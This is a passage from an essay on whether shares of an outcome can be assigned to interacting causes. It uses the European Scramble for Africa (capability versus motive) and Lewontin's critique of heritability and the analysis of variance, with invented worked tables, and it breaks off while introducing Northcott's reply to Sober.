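# Can Shares of an Outcome Be Assigned to Capability and Motive When They Interact?

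## What does it mean to ask how much of the Scramble for Africa was due to technology?

Events usually have several causes, and people often want to know how much of an event each cause accounts for. Courts ask this about two drivers in a collision, and historians ask it about many events. The question sometimes has a plain answer, but it may have none when the causes interact, so that the effect of one depends on the other. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that, in such cases, a single outcome can't be divided into amounts due to each cause.

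Two disputes depend on whether he was right. Historians disagree about how much of the European conquest of Africa was due to technology and how much to ambition. People who worry about artificial intelligence disagree about whether the danger lies mainly in what AI systems will be able to do or in misalignment, meaning that the systems pursue aims or behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. The African dispute is the easier place to begin because it is older and we know how the conquest ended.

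### The Scramble

The Scramble for Africa was the period from about 1880 to 1914 when seven European states (Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Italy) divided, conquered and occupied nearly the whole continent. In 1880 Europeans held little beyond the coasts. Britain ruled Freetown, the island of Lagos and the south of the Gold Coast (now Ghana). Portugal ruled some coastal strips of Angola and Mozambique, and France had colonised Algeria. Foreign rule reached far inland only in southern Africa. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent, according to Boahen's (2021) *L'Afrique Face au Défi Colonial*, the opening chapter of a volume in UNESCO's history of Africa.

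Estimates of how much of Africa Europeans controlled in 1880 vary. Boahen puts about 80 percent of the continent's territory under its own kings, queens and heads of clans in that year. Macmillan's *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*, a textbook account, puts European control at barely 20 percent in 1880 and over 90 percent by 1914, while Macmillan's *The European Presence in Africa Before 1880* gives only 10 percent for the earlier date. Some of the gap may come from land that neither Africans nor European states governed. The map of Africa in 1880 in Boahen (1990), *Africa under Colonial Domination 1880-1935*, the abridged English edition of the UNESCO volume, marks Turkish possessions and independent republics of the Boers, the descendants of Dutch settlers. Depending on the starting figure, the European share rose by 70 or 80 percentage points in little more than thirty years.

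European expansion in Africa sped up in the late 1870s. Leopold II of Belgium called a conference on Africa in 1876 and three years later hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to work in the Congo. Portugal sent several expeditions, and France began to push east across the Western Sudan. Britain and Germany had preferred informal control, which gave them trade and influence without the cost of governing, but from the end of 1883 they too began to annex territory. A conference in Berlin, from November 1884 to February 1885, required any state that claimed a stretch of African coast to notify the other signatories and show that it had enough authority there to protect existing rights.

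Armies followed the treaties. In 1898 French troops captured Samori Ture, who ruled an empire in West Africa and had modernised its army. The same year, Britain reconquered the Sudan in a campaign that killed more than 20,000 Sudanese. Italy invaded Ethiopia but lost at Adowa in 1896. Boahen's volume treats the conquest as almost complete by 1902, though fighting in German East Africa continued until 1907.

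European powers claimed much of Africa before they occupied it. The historian John Mackenzie reports that readers of J. Scott Keltie's *The Partition of Africa* (1893) were enthralled to learn that more than 10 million square miles and over 100 million people had come under European rule in little more than a decade. That is about 26 million square kilometres, and Uzoigwe (2021), in *Partage européen et Conquête de l’Afrique*, puts the whole continent at 28 million. European armies had occupied nothing like that much by 1893, so the figure must consist largely of claims. This matters for any question about causes, because diplomats can claim land without machine guns, but their governments may need them to hold it.

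### Means and motives

Historians usually name a handful of inventions to explain how fairly small European forces conquered so much of Africa. Steam-powered gunboats could enter rivers that had been closed to sailing ships. Quinine, taken as a preventive, made malaria far less of a threat. Before that, tropical disease killed more than half of the Europeans on some early expeditions into the interior, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a digest of a 1979 article by the historian Daniel Headrick. The telegraph let governments direct campaigns from a distance.

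European troops also had better guns. Most African armies fought with bows, spears or old muskets loaded through the muzzle. European troops had breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear. By Boahen's figures, these fired about ten times as fast as the muskets, with six times the charge. The Europeans also had the Maxim gun, an early machine gun. In 1890 the imperial powers agreed not to sell arms to Africans.

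Boahen's volume lists European advantages other than inventions. Europeans knew more about Africa than Africans knew about Europe, they had far more money, and they avoided war with one another while African states went on fighting their neighbours. But the volume calls military and technological superiority "easily the most decisive factor".

In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples*, Headrick (2010) lists the conquerors' varied motives. Some hoped to spread Christianity or Western law and culture. Others wanted commodities, markets or somewhere to invest, and others wanted personal glory, national prestige or a strategic advantage. Many had several of these motives at once. Historians have argued since the 1880s about which mattered most, and Uzoigwe sorts their theories into economic, psychological, diplomatic and African ones.

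The inventions, which in the Scramble were the technical and medical means of conquest, count here as capability, meaning what an actor is able to do. The aims count as motive, meaning what an actor is disposed to pursue. The two overlap somewhat, since Headrick himself remarks that a technological advantage is also a motive for conquest, but the distinction is clear enough to state his complaint.

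Headrick's complaint is that historians concentrated on motive. Most of them, he writes, took for granted that Europe and the United States had the technical and financial means to act on their ambitions. A few mentioned the means as "prerequisites" or "a power advantage" and moved on, and others thought the matter too trivial to mention. He tried to fill this gap with a 1979 article and the book that grew out of it, *The Tools of Empire* (1981).

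This is fairer to some historians than to others. Uzoigwe asks why Europeans partitioned Africa when they did and why Africans could not hold them off. He uses theories of motive to explain the timing, and guns, medicine and money to explain the defeat. He does account for capability, then, but his two answers give no way to weigh it against motive.

In *Power over Peoples*, Headrick reports that scholars have come to widely accept technology as a "necessary, if not sufficient" part of any account of the New Imperialism, in Asia as well as in Africa. The New Imperialism was the wider burst of empire-building that began in the middle of the nineteenth century and included the Scramble. It did much to raise the share of the world's land under European control from 35 percent in 1800 to 84.4 percent in 1914. A reviewer in Connections repeats Headrick's verdict almost word for word and calls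 him highly reliable on industrial technology, but judges his map of empires in Africa wrong "in almost every particular".

### Why "necessary" is not a share

A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and insufficient if it could be present and the outcome still not happen. Headrick addresses both. The Portuguese failed for centuries to repeat in Africa what the Spaniards had done in the Americas, and he attributes this mainly to disease, so they had the motive without the means. He also points out that no technology forces anyone to use it. The nuclear powers have not used their atomic weapons since 1945.

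None of this gives technology a share of the Scramble, if shares are parts of an outcome that are each credited to one cause and add up to the whole. Headrick remarks that events require both motives and means, which suggests that technology and motive were each necessary for the Scramble. If so, removing either one would have prevented the entire Scramble, just as removing either the match or the oxygen would prevent a fire. If each cause gets credit for whatever disappears in its absence, each gets 100 percent, and the total is 200 percent.

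Whether technology was necessary also depends on the outcome being explained. Headrick holds that the revolution in firearms made expansion "not only possible but cheap, easy, and rapid", but conquest can be possible without being cheap, easy, or rapid. France began its conquest of Algeria in 1830 with older weapons, and Headrick describes that conquest as very costly. So the new guns may have been necessary for a quick and cheap conquest but not for a slow and expensive one. A yes-or-no answer about necessity leaves out these differences of degree, which are what anyone asking "how much" wants to know.

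### An invented example

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how two causes can combine. Each cell gives the territory that Europeans take, in arbitrary units, for one combination of capability and motive. Old capability might be muskets and no quinine, and new capability the rifles, steamboats and medicine of the late nineteenth century. The old motive might be a preference for informal control, and the new motive a drive to annex.

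| Territory taken (invented) | Old motive | New motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Old capability** | 10 | 30 |
| **New capability** | 20 | 60 |

With the old capability and the old motive, Europeans take 10 units of territory. With only the new capability they take 20, a gain of 10, and with only the new motive they take 30, a gain of 20. With both they take 60, a gain of 50. The two separate gains add up to 30, so the other 20 units appear only when the two changes come together.

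Causes are additive when their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each has alone. If capability and motive were additive, the bottom right cell would hold 40, which is the original 10 plus the separate gains of 10 and 20. It holds 60, and the extra 20 comes from interaction, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. New capability adds 10 units under the old motive and 30 under the new one. New motive adds 20 units with the old capability and 40 with the new. This pattern could arise because a steamboat is of little use to a government that doesn't want to rule the interior, and a government that does want to rule it will achieve little if its soldiers die of malaria on the way there.

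Interaction can follow a simple rule. In the table, new capability doubles the territory whatever the motive, and new motive triples it whatever the capability, so together they raise it from 10 to 60. Because the two causes multiply, their separate effects do not add up to their combined effect.

Each of these gains depends on a baseline, the alternative level to which we compare a cause's actual level. In the table, the baseline for each cause is its old level, but in real history somebody has to choose it. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, the British army into the 1830s used a musket much like the one it carried at the Battle of Blenheim in 1704. Rifling and better ammunition then brought the muzzle-loader to its peak, and the breech-loader and finally the Maxim gun followed. A historian who uses the musket of the 1830s as the baseline is asking about all of this progress,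 while one who uses the breech-loader is asking only about the Maxim gun. Historians must also choose a baseline for motive, because the alternative to a drive to annex might be informal control or no interest in Africa at all.

History gives us less information than the table because it ran only once, from some starting cell to the bottom right. Even the starting cell is open to argument, since Europeans had steamboats and quinine well before 1880.

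Someone who asks how much of the Scramble was due to technology could be asking at least three questions. The first is how much each cause supplied, as one might ask how much of a dinner bill each of two friends paid. Of the 60 units, how many came from capability and how many from motive? The second is how much difference each cause made. For example, how much less territory would Europeans have taken if their capability had stayed at its baseline and everything else had been the same? The third is about variation between cases. Europeans took more land in some regions and decades than in others, so how much of that variation does capability account for, and how much does motive?

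## Why did Lewontin hold that interacting causes have no separate shares?

Lewontin thought that when causes interact, the question of how much each one contributed to a single outcome has no answer. He also thought that scientists who try to avoid this problem by measuring variation between cases learn much less about causes than they suppose. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of his 1974 article, makes both arguments. He was writing about genes and environments, but little of his reasoning depends on biology, and it applies just as well to capability and motive. Most of his critics accept his argument about single outcomes and dispute only the one about variation.

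### The quarrel over IQ

In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article on how far schooling could raise IQ scores. He relied on heritability, the fraction of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. In a commentary published beside Lewontin's reprinted article, the neuroscientist Steven Rose recalls that Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80 percent. Jensen inferred that environment could not explain the gap in average scores between black and white Americans.

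Jensen wrote cautiously that genetic factors were "strongly implicated" in the gap. Lewontin took this as a polite way of saying that most of it was genetic, as Shen and Feldman (2022) recount in *Diversity and its causes*. He replied in 1970 with examples from plants. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, discusses a later version of one of them. Two samples of seed from the same genetically mixed variety are planted in separate pots of washed sand. Both pots get growth solution, but one solution lacks nitrogen. Conditions are uniform within each pot, so differences in height there are entirely genetic. The difference in average height between the pots, however, is due to the nitrogen. Genetic variation within each group therefore does not show that the gap between the groups is genetic.

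Lewontin's 1974 article was more general. Two papers by the geneticist Newton Morton and his colleagues, in the same issue of the *American Journal of Human Genetics*, criticised existing estimates of heritability. Morton warned readers not to treat heritability as a measure of how well treatment or schooling could change a trait. Lewontin agreed that a simple change in the environment can alter even a trait with a heritability of 1. Otherwise, he points out, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable, and they aren't. But he thought Morton still relied on the statistical method that had led people to misread heritability, and he set out to show what was wrong with that method.

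### Walls, plants and single outcomes

Scientists sometimes have to tell apart causes that exclude each other. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's disorder comes from two copies of one rare, harmful gene or from many ordinary genes, each with a small effect, acting together with the environment. In principle every patient falls into one group or the other, and the answer may affect both the treatment and the advice to parents about their next child. A historian faces the same problem when asking whether malaria or an ambush destroyed a lost expedition.

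Every person's height comes from genes acting in a particular series of environments, so nobody can sort people into those whose genes made them tall and those whose environment did. Lewontin blames the long quarrel over nature and nurture on people asking which of the two produced a trait, when both always do.

Lewontin writes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of an individual event. Because the problem is conceptual, better measurements or fuller records wouldn't solve it. He says such values are possible only if the causes are utterly independent.

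Lewontin illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can divide the credit by counting the bricks each man laid. But suppose one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying. Comparing their work by the volume of material each man handled would then be absurd. He finds it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

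Lewontin treats these cases as obvious and gives no proof. I think most readers will accept his verdict on each, but it's less clear that interaction is the reason for it. The philosopher Elliott Sober later argued that the real obstacle is the lack of a common unit, a single quantity that both causes supply.

Interaction does make it hard to assign shares in the invented table of the Scramble. Of the 60 units that Europeans take with the new capability and the new motive, 20 appear only when both are present, and nothing in the table justifies crediting those 20 to capability rather than motive. Someone could split them evenly, but that would be a rule they had chosen themselves.

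Egeland (2023) reports in *Heritability and Etiology* that researchers who work on the concepts and methods of behavioural genetics generally accept this part of Lewontin's case. They agree that it makes no sense to say that 50 of a person's 70 kilograms are due to genes and 20 to environment. The report is stronger evidence because Egeland defends heritability.

### Splitting up the variation

Even if we can't ask how much of a man's height came from his genes, we can ask why he is taller than average. Scientists can compare his height with the average for people who share his genes and with the average for people who share his environment. They can do this across a whole population with the analysis of variance, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1918. Variance is the average of the squared distances between each case and the overall average.

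Lewontin writes the model behind the method as an equation:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is one individual's score on the trait, and m is the population average. G is the average score of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE is the part of the deviation that remains, for people with those genes in that environment, after subtracting the genetic and environmental deviations. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction. The last term, e, covers measurement error and other accidents that affect one individual.

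We can apply the equation to the Scramble, with capability and motive replacing genes and environment, and ignoring accidents. Suppose that the four cells of the invented table are four equally common kinds of region. The average region loses 30 units of territory to Europeans. Regions that face the new capability lose 40 on average, and regions that face the new motive lose 45. A region that faces both loses 60, which is 30 more than average. Of these 30 units, 10 are associated with capability (40 − 30), 15 are associated with motive (45 − 30), and the remaining 5 are the interaction.

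To get shares of the variance, we do this for all four kinds of region, square the deviations and average them. The result is 100 for capability, 225 for motive and 25 for the interaction, which gives a total variance of 350. So capability accounts for 28.6 percent of the variance, motive for 64.3 percent and the interaction for 7.1 percent. These figures are precise, add up to 100 percent, and seem to show that motive matters more than capability.

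Lewontin objects that the equation is true by definition. The interaction came out as 5 because that number makes the two sides equal. The equation would balance for any table, however the causes worked, so we can't learn anything about them from the equation alone.

He also points out that every term in the equation is in units of the outcome. The 10 units that go with capability are units of territory, not of guns or quinine. A cause may have a small figure because it hardly varied from case to case, or because it varied a great deal and had little effect. An analyst who has only the shares can't tell which. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, makes the same point about heritability. A heritability near 1 may mean that a trait is insensitive to the environment, or only that everyone in the population lives in much the same environment. Heritability can be near 0 even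 when genes are vital to the trait, if everyone has the same ones.

Someone studying the Scramble for Africa could easily mistake a cause's share of the variation for its importance. If every European army had carried the same rifle, rifles would account for none of the variation in how much land each army took, but they might still have been the reason all the armies won.

### The same causes with different shares

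The result also depends on which cases are common. Suppose the drive to annex spreads, so that 90 percent of regions now face the new motive, while half of all regions still face the new capability. Europeans take the same territory under each combination as before, and only the mix of cases changes.

| Invented population | Average territory | Capability: variance (share) | Motive: variance (share) | Interaction: variance (share) | Total variance |
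|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | 30 | 100 (28.6%) | 225 (64.3%) | 25 (7.1%) | 350 |
| New motive in 90% of cases, capability evenly split | 42 | 196 (68.5%) | 81 (28.3%) | 9 (3.1%) | 286 |

Capability now accounts for more of the variance than motive does, although no cell in the table of causes has changed. Motive accounts for less than before because most regions now face the same motive. Capability accounts for more because it adds 30 units under that new motive, compared with 10 under the old one.

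Capability's variance nearly doubled, from 100 to 196, even though only motive changed and the mix of old and new capability stayed the same. Lewontin makes the same complaint about genes and environment. The variance credited to genes depends on which environments are common, and the variance credited to the environment likewise depends on which genes are common. He concludes that the apparent separation of causes is "a pure illusion".

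The shift is just as odd for a single region. A region that faces both the new capability and the new motive loses 60 units in either population. In the first, its deviation from the average consists of 10 units for capability, 15 for motive and 5 for interaction. In the second, it consists of 14 for capability, 3 for motive and 1 for interaction. The region is the same in both, and an explanation of why it lost its land shouldn't depend on how common its circumstances were elsewhere.

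Lewontin calls the method a local analysis because it describes one population at one time and place. The word "local" understates the problem for historians, who must first decide which cases belong to the population. A historian of the Scramble might compare African regions between 1880 and 1914, or all European conquests since 1800, and would probably get different shares for each.

### Norms of reaction

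Lewontin wanted scientists to study the table of causes itself, which geneticists call a norm of reaction. It gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment, however rare. The invented Scramble table is a very small table of this kind. Lewontin draws his as graphs, with an environmental variable such as temperature on the horizontal axis, the trait on the vertical axis, and one line for each genotype (genetic make-up).

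In one of Lewontin's graphs, two lines, one for each genotype, slope upwards with temperature and cross. If we count all temperatures equally, the two genotypes do equally well on average, and there is a strong interaction, since each is better in part of the range. But if most of the population lives in the cold, where one genotype is always ahead, an analysis of variance would find a strong effect of genes and very little interaction. In another graph, the activity of an enzyme rises and then falls as the temperature increases, and it peaks at a different temperature for each genotype. If the population lives mainly to one side of the point where the curves cross, analysts will find large effects of genes and temperature and almost no interaction. Over the full range, they will find small effects of genes and temperature and a large interaction.

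Lewontin shows that holding the environment constant can increase the total variation. If the lines for different genotypes on a graph are close together at ordinary temperatures and far apart at high ones, keeping everyone at a high temperature makes people with different genotypes differ more. This undermines a natural reading of variance shares, on which removing a source of variation must reduce the total. Jensen had relied on that reading when he explained the genetic variance as the variation that would be left if the environment were constant.

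The same thing happens in the Scramble table. With all four combinations equally common, the total variance is 350, and capability's share is 28.6 percent. If capability produced that share of the variation, the variance should fall to 250 when every region faced the same capability. But if every region faces the new capability, half lose 20 units and half lose 60, and the variance rises to 400. If every region faces the old capability, half lose 10 and half lose 30, and the variance falls to 100.

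The biologist Lancelot Hogben put a version of this problem to Fisher in the 1930s. Lu and Bourrat (2022) work through it in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, using an invented population of plants. The population has two equally common genotypes, each spread evenly over three temperatures. At those temperatures, the first genotype grows to 5, 10 and 15 units, and the second to 27, 20 and 13. Genes account for 50.3 percent of the variance in height. If every plant had the first genotype, the variance would fall by 66.4 percent, and if every plant had the second, it would fall by 34.2 percent. The 50.3 percent is the average of these two reductions.

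The same is true of the Scramble, since 250 is midway between 400 and 100. So when the mix of cases is even, a variance share corresponds to something in the table, namely the average result of two changes that nobody could make together. Anyone planning to make one of the changes would need the table to know what it would do.

How much this matters in practice depends on what real norms of reaction are like. Lewontin graphed some from experiments that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944 on the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They took fourth chromosomes from a wild population, bred flies with two identical copies of each, and measured how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees Celsius. A few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature, probably because each had a single harmful gene with a strong effect. Most did well at some temperatures and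 badly at others. Their lines cross repeatedly on the graph, and some are much steeper than others.

In 1940, Jens Clausen and colleagues had also shown, in experiments on plants from different habitats, that causes could be far from additive. After the article appeared, Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta experimented on *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. According to Shen and Feldman, they found that temperature affected the number of bristles differently in different strains.

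This isn't much evidence, and Lewontin admits that norms of reaction are hard to get. For complex human traits he thinks they are impossible to measure, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. Some defenders of heritability argue that if nobody can produce norms of reaction for human traits, they are no serious rival to the analysis of variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* replies that this doesn't necessarily weaken his criticism, because a norm of reaction holds more information than an analysis of variance wherever scientists can get one. That seems right to me, since the difficulty of getting norms of reaction doesn't make shares a good substitute for them.

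### The exception for additive causes

Lewontin allows one case in which the analysis of variance reveals how causes work. If the lines on the graph are parallel, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The causes are then additive, and differences between genotypes or between environments measured in one population will hold in others.

Lu and Bourrat illustrate this too, by changing the second genotype's heights to 15, 20 and 25 units so that it is always 10 units taller than the first. Genes now account for 60 percent of the variance. If every plant had the same genotype, the variance would fall by exactly 60 percent, whichever genotype it was. Here heritability has a clear causal meaning, as the proportion by which the variance would fall if the genetic differences disappeared.

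Lewontin goes a little too far, however, when he says that the mix of genotypes and environments becomes irrelevant once causes are additive. The mix then doesn't change the effects, but it still changes the shares. Suppose that Europeans with both the new capability and the new motive take 40 units instead of 60, so that capability always adds 10 units and motive always adds 20. If all four combinations are equally common, capability accounts for 20 percent of the variance and motive for 80 percent. If 90 percent of regions face the new motive, the shares become 41 and 59 percent. So even in the best case for the method, a historian who wants a stable answer should report the effects of 10 and 20 units rather than the percentages.

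The interaction in the original table depends on the scale used to measure territory. New capability always doubles the territory and new motive always triples it, so the two causes are additive on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. Even on that scale, their shares of the variance depend on how common each cause is. When all combinations are equally common, capability accounts for about 28 percent of the variance. When 90 percent of regions face the new motive, capability accounts for about 53 percent, so the cause with the larger share changes again. These are also shares of the variance in the logarithm of territory, which is not what most people have in mind when they ask how much of Africa was lost to guns.

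Lewontin reviews the reasons researchers give for assuming, often without showing it, that causes are additive. Some appeal to simplicity, which he calls a prejudice about how the world is built. Others say that an additive model is a good first approximation, as when mathematicians replace a curve with a straight line. He answers that the approximation is good only near the point where the line touches the curve, so people who use it have given up any claim about distant conditions. Others found little interaction in their own analyses, but analysts who sample a narrow range of environments usually find little, even when there is plenty over the full range. Lewontin is harshest about a graph of Jensen's in which the lines for different genotypes never cross as environments become richer, saying there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for it.

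### The replies

Defenders of heritability argue that shares of variance carry information about causes. They rarely defend assigning shares of a single outcome, so their replies address Lewontin's argument about variation but not his examples of the wall and the plant.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic is the most combative of them. Oftedal sets out four claims from a 1993 paper by Sesardic. He holds that a local analysis is still a causal analysis, and that its results should carry over to other populations if the environments are similar enough. He also holds that additive causes are less rare than Lewontin thinks, and that heritability is useful in research, such as for finding which factors play a part in cancer.

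Oftedal finds the point about local analysis convincing. We can show that one thing causes another in some setting by showing that a difference in the first makes a difference to the second in that setting. She is more doubtful about the rest. It's hard to know when two environments are similar, since families of the same social class may differ in ways that matter a great deal for IQ. Sesardic also has no direct evidence that causes of human behaviour are additive, and mostly cites authors who say that interaction is difficult to find. She accepts that local analysis is useful when scientists only want to pick out factors worth studying, but not when governments want to know whether a policy will work.

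She thinks Lewontin and Sesardic mean different things by a cause, and she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain the difference. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause. The wiring and the software are structuring causes, which people take for granted when they ask why the cursor moved. Sesardic treats genetic differences as the trigger and the environment as a fixed background, while Lewontin asks what would happen if the background changed. Both questions are reasonable, and historians ask both. A historian who takes the drive to annex as given will ask what the new weapons added. Another may ask whether the same weapons would have led to conquest under governments content with informal control.

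This explains the quarrel quite well, and I think it shows that Lewontin overstated his case. He ends by asking his colleagues to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". The sociologist Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees that heritability is a poor substitute for understanding how causes act, but calls "useless" a mistake. An estimate for one population is meaningful if people remember that it holds only for that population.

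*Sacerdote Replies*, an economist's blog post, gives a concrete use for shares of variance. If family environment accounts for half of the variance in some outcome, then improving a child's environment by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, improves the outcome by about 0.7 standard deviations. If it accounts for only a tenth, the gain is about 0.3. Somebody deciding whether to pay for the improvement would want to know this. The post also reports that another economist, Bill Dickens, objects that what matters for policy is the regression coefficient, which is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the cause.

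The Scramble table suggests that they are both right. When all combinations are equally common, a one-standard-deviation increase in capability adds 10 units of territory, and the same increase in motive adds 15. The figures are 14 and 9 when 90 percent of regions face the new motive. Each pair is correct for its own population. The figure for motive is lower in the second population because motives hardly differ there, which makes a standard deviation a smaller change. Going from the old motive to the new one still adds 30 units on average.

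Egeland argues that Lewontin asked too much of causal knowledge by wanting an analysis that would hold across the whole range of conditions and explain how genes have their effects. By that standard, Egeland says, we couldn't know that sugar causes diabetes, since nobody has studied sugar under every possible condition, and a child couldn't know that caffeine keeps people awake without knowing what it does in the brain. These objections are fair, but Egeland concludes only that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences are among the causes of differences in a trait. Lewontin could accept this and lose very little, because it tells us little about how much genetic differences contribute.

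Other defenders address a complication that Lewontin raised in passing: genes and environments often go together. Lewontin imagines a case in which body chemistry affects skin colour, skin colour leads to discrimination in hiring, and discrimination leads to low income. An analyst who looked only at the variance would report that economic success is heritable. Egeland describes a similar thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues, in which a society keeps red-haired children out of school and the children then do badly on tests.

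Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose counting all trait variance that begins with genetic variance as part of heritability. This would make the red-haired children's poor results heritable, which may sound perverse. Lynch (2017), in *Heritability and causal reasoning*, suggests that ideas about agency and blame affect scholars' intuitions in such cases. Lynch and Bourrat's proposal makes the word "heritability" more consistent, but it doesn't help with interaction. Lewontin's difficulty arises in the Scramble table even when every combination is equally common, which makes capability and motive independent.

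Bourrat interprets heritability as a claim about causal influence and treats locality as a matter of degree, since a relation between genes and a trait may hold over a wide or narrow range of conditions. This seems to me the most useful way to interpret Lewontin's argument about variation. How far we can trust a variance share outside the population where it was estimated depends on how stable the relation is, which we have to find out case by case.

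For human traits, people still disagree about how stable it is. Egeland notes that researchers have replicated few large interactions between genes and environment. The geneticist's post *Gene-environment interactions* calls them "ubiquitous yet undetectable", and if that is right, the shortage of confirmed findings tells us very little about how common they are. Since the 2000s geneticists have also been able to look for associations between traits and hundreds of thousands of points in the genome. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a growing consensus among philosophers that these methods have not removed the old problems. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer agrees, at least about behaviour. In his recent post *Missing Heritability Revisited*, he writes that we can analyse variance but "we can't analyze causes", because we know almost nothing about how genetic differences produce differences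 in behaviour.

A few replies come closer to addressing single outcomes, including one by the philosopher Omri Tal, who uses probability to ask what heritability implies about a particular individual. His answer concerns how likely certain genes are to push a trait away from the average, and it does not divide the trait into parts. He concedes that trying to separate the effects of genes and environment "is futile" where interaction is substantial (quoted in Lu and Bourrat).

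Lu and Bourrat use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for working out what would happen if someone intervened on a cause. Their example is a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen, so the causes interact as strongly as causes can. Striking the match raises the probability of a fire by the probability that there is oxygen in the room. Supplying oxygen raises it by the probability that someone strikes a match. On Earth there is nearly always oxygen and people seldom strike matches, so the match comes out as far more important, as most people would say.

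Lu and Bourrat have ranked the match and the oxygen as causes of the fire without assigning each a share of it. The philosopher Robert Northcott also prefers to ask how much difference each cause made. But this ranking, like the variance shares, depends on how common each cause is. In a chamber kept free of oxygen, where a machine strikes matches all day, oxygen would be the more important cause, though a fire would still need a match.

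## Does the trouble lie in interaction or in the lack of a common unit?

Lewontin argued that shares can't be assigned because the causes interact. Sober agreed that nobody can divide a person's height between genes and environment, but for a different reason. His *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1994, reprinted from 1988) starts with a question of the same form that physicists can answer.

### A particle and a person

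When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, physicists can work out how much of its acceleration is due to each. Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law give the two forces, and dividing each force by the particle's mass gives the acceleration it induces. If gravity induces 3 units of acceleration and electricity induces 2 in the same direction, the particle accelerates by 5 units, and gravity's share is 60 percent.

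Sober points out that this answers two questions at once. The first is what gravity contributed, or how much of the acceleration it supplied. The second is what difference gravity made, or how much the acceleration would have changed if gravity had been absent and all else the same. Both answers are 3 here because the forces are additive, or, in John Stuart Mill's phrase, obey the composition of causes.

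Even forces don't always have shares in the everyday sense. If the electrical force opposes gravity, gravity might contribute 3 units of acceleration and electricity minus 2, for a total of 1. These contributions still add up to the whole, but few people would accept that gravity was responsible for 300 percent of the acceleration.

Sober contrasts the particle with a person, Jane, whose height depends on her genes and her environment. The physicist's method fails here because Jane would have no height if she had genes but no environment, or an environment but no genes. We can still ask about differences. If Jane is 165 centimetres tall and would have been 157 on a poorer diet, her actual diet made a difference of 8 centimetres compared with the poorer one. But this does not mean that her diet contributed 8 centimetres of her height and her genes the other 157.

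He then imagines a world in which Jane's question would have an answer. Genes and environment each supply "height particles", and a person's height depends on how many she receives. If each particle adds a millimetre, and Jane gets 900 from her genes and 750 from her environment, we can say how much of her height came from each. Sober concludes that causes have contributions only if they are "commensurable in the way they produce their effects", which means they need a common unit. Gravity and electricity have one, because both supply force. Real genes and real food don't both supply anything we could count in this way.

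Someone who counted Jane's height particles would need to know only about Jane. Sober calls such an answer local because facts about the case itself settle it. Lewontin used "local" for almost the opposite idea, a result that holds for only one population. From here on, this report uses the word in Sober's sense.

### Why additivity is not the test

Sober holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a local answer. We can adapt Lewontin's bricklayers to show why it isn't necessary. Suppose one man working alone lays 300 bricks in a day and another lays 200. When they work side by side they race, and they lay 400 and 300. Their effects aren't additive, because together they lay 700 bricks rather than 500. But we can count each man's bricks and say that the faster man laid 400.

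In this example, each man's contribution is not the same as the difference he made. The faster man laid 400 bricks, but without him his partner would have laid only 200, so he made a difference of 500. The slower man laid 300 and made a difference of 400. The contributions add up to the 700 bricks in the wall, while the differences add up to 900. Because of the interaction, the differences cannot serve as shares of the wall, though the contributions still can.

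The additive version of the invented Scramble table, where new capability always adds 10 units and new motive always adds 20, bears on the other half of Sober's claim. These figures come from comparing this region with others, or with what would have happened to it without the new capability or motive. Nothing in the region itself distinguishes land lost to rifles from land lost to ambition. Europeans took the remaining 10 units with the old capability and the old motive together, and we have no way to divide those either.

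Sober also has an example from physics in which nobody could blame ignorance of the mechanism. The distance a cannonball travels depends on its muzzle velocity, which is its speed as it leaves the barrel, and on the angle of the barrel. Over flat ground, ignoring the air, the range is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the muzzle velocity, θ is the angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 10 metres per second squared. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, the ball goes about 1,000 metres. We know everything relevant about this shot, and we still can't say how many of the metres came from the speed and how many from the angle. Differences are easy to find, however. Halving the speed would shorten the shot by 750 metres, and lowering the barrel to 15 degrees would shorten it by 500.

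Taking logarithms makes speed and angle additive, but it doesn't show how much of the range came from each, because the sizes of the parts depend on our choice of units. The logarithm of the range (to base 10) is 3, made up of 4 for the speed, 0 for the angle and minus 1 for gravity. If we measure the speed of the same shot in kilometres per hour, its part rises to about 5.1 and the constant falls by the same amount.

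This changes Lewontin's reasoning but not his conclusions. He was right that comparing the mortar with the bricks is absurd, but the reason is that the two men supply different things. If both men laid bricks, we could count each man's bricks even if they affected each other's work. For the Scramble, the question is then whether capability and motive supply the same thing.

### Lightning, a dog and a gust of wind

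Northcott (2005) thinks Sober replaced one wrong test with another. He argues in *Comparing apples with oranges* that a common unit is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two causes.

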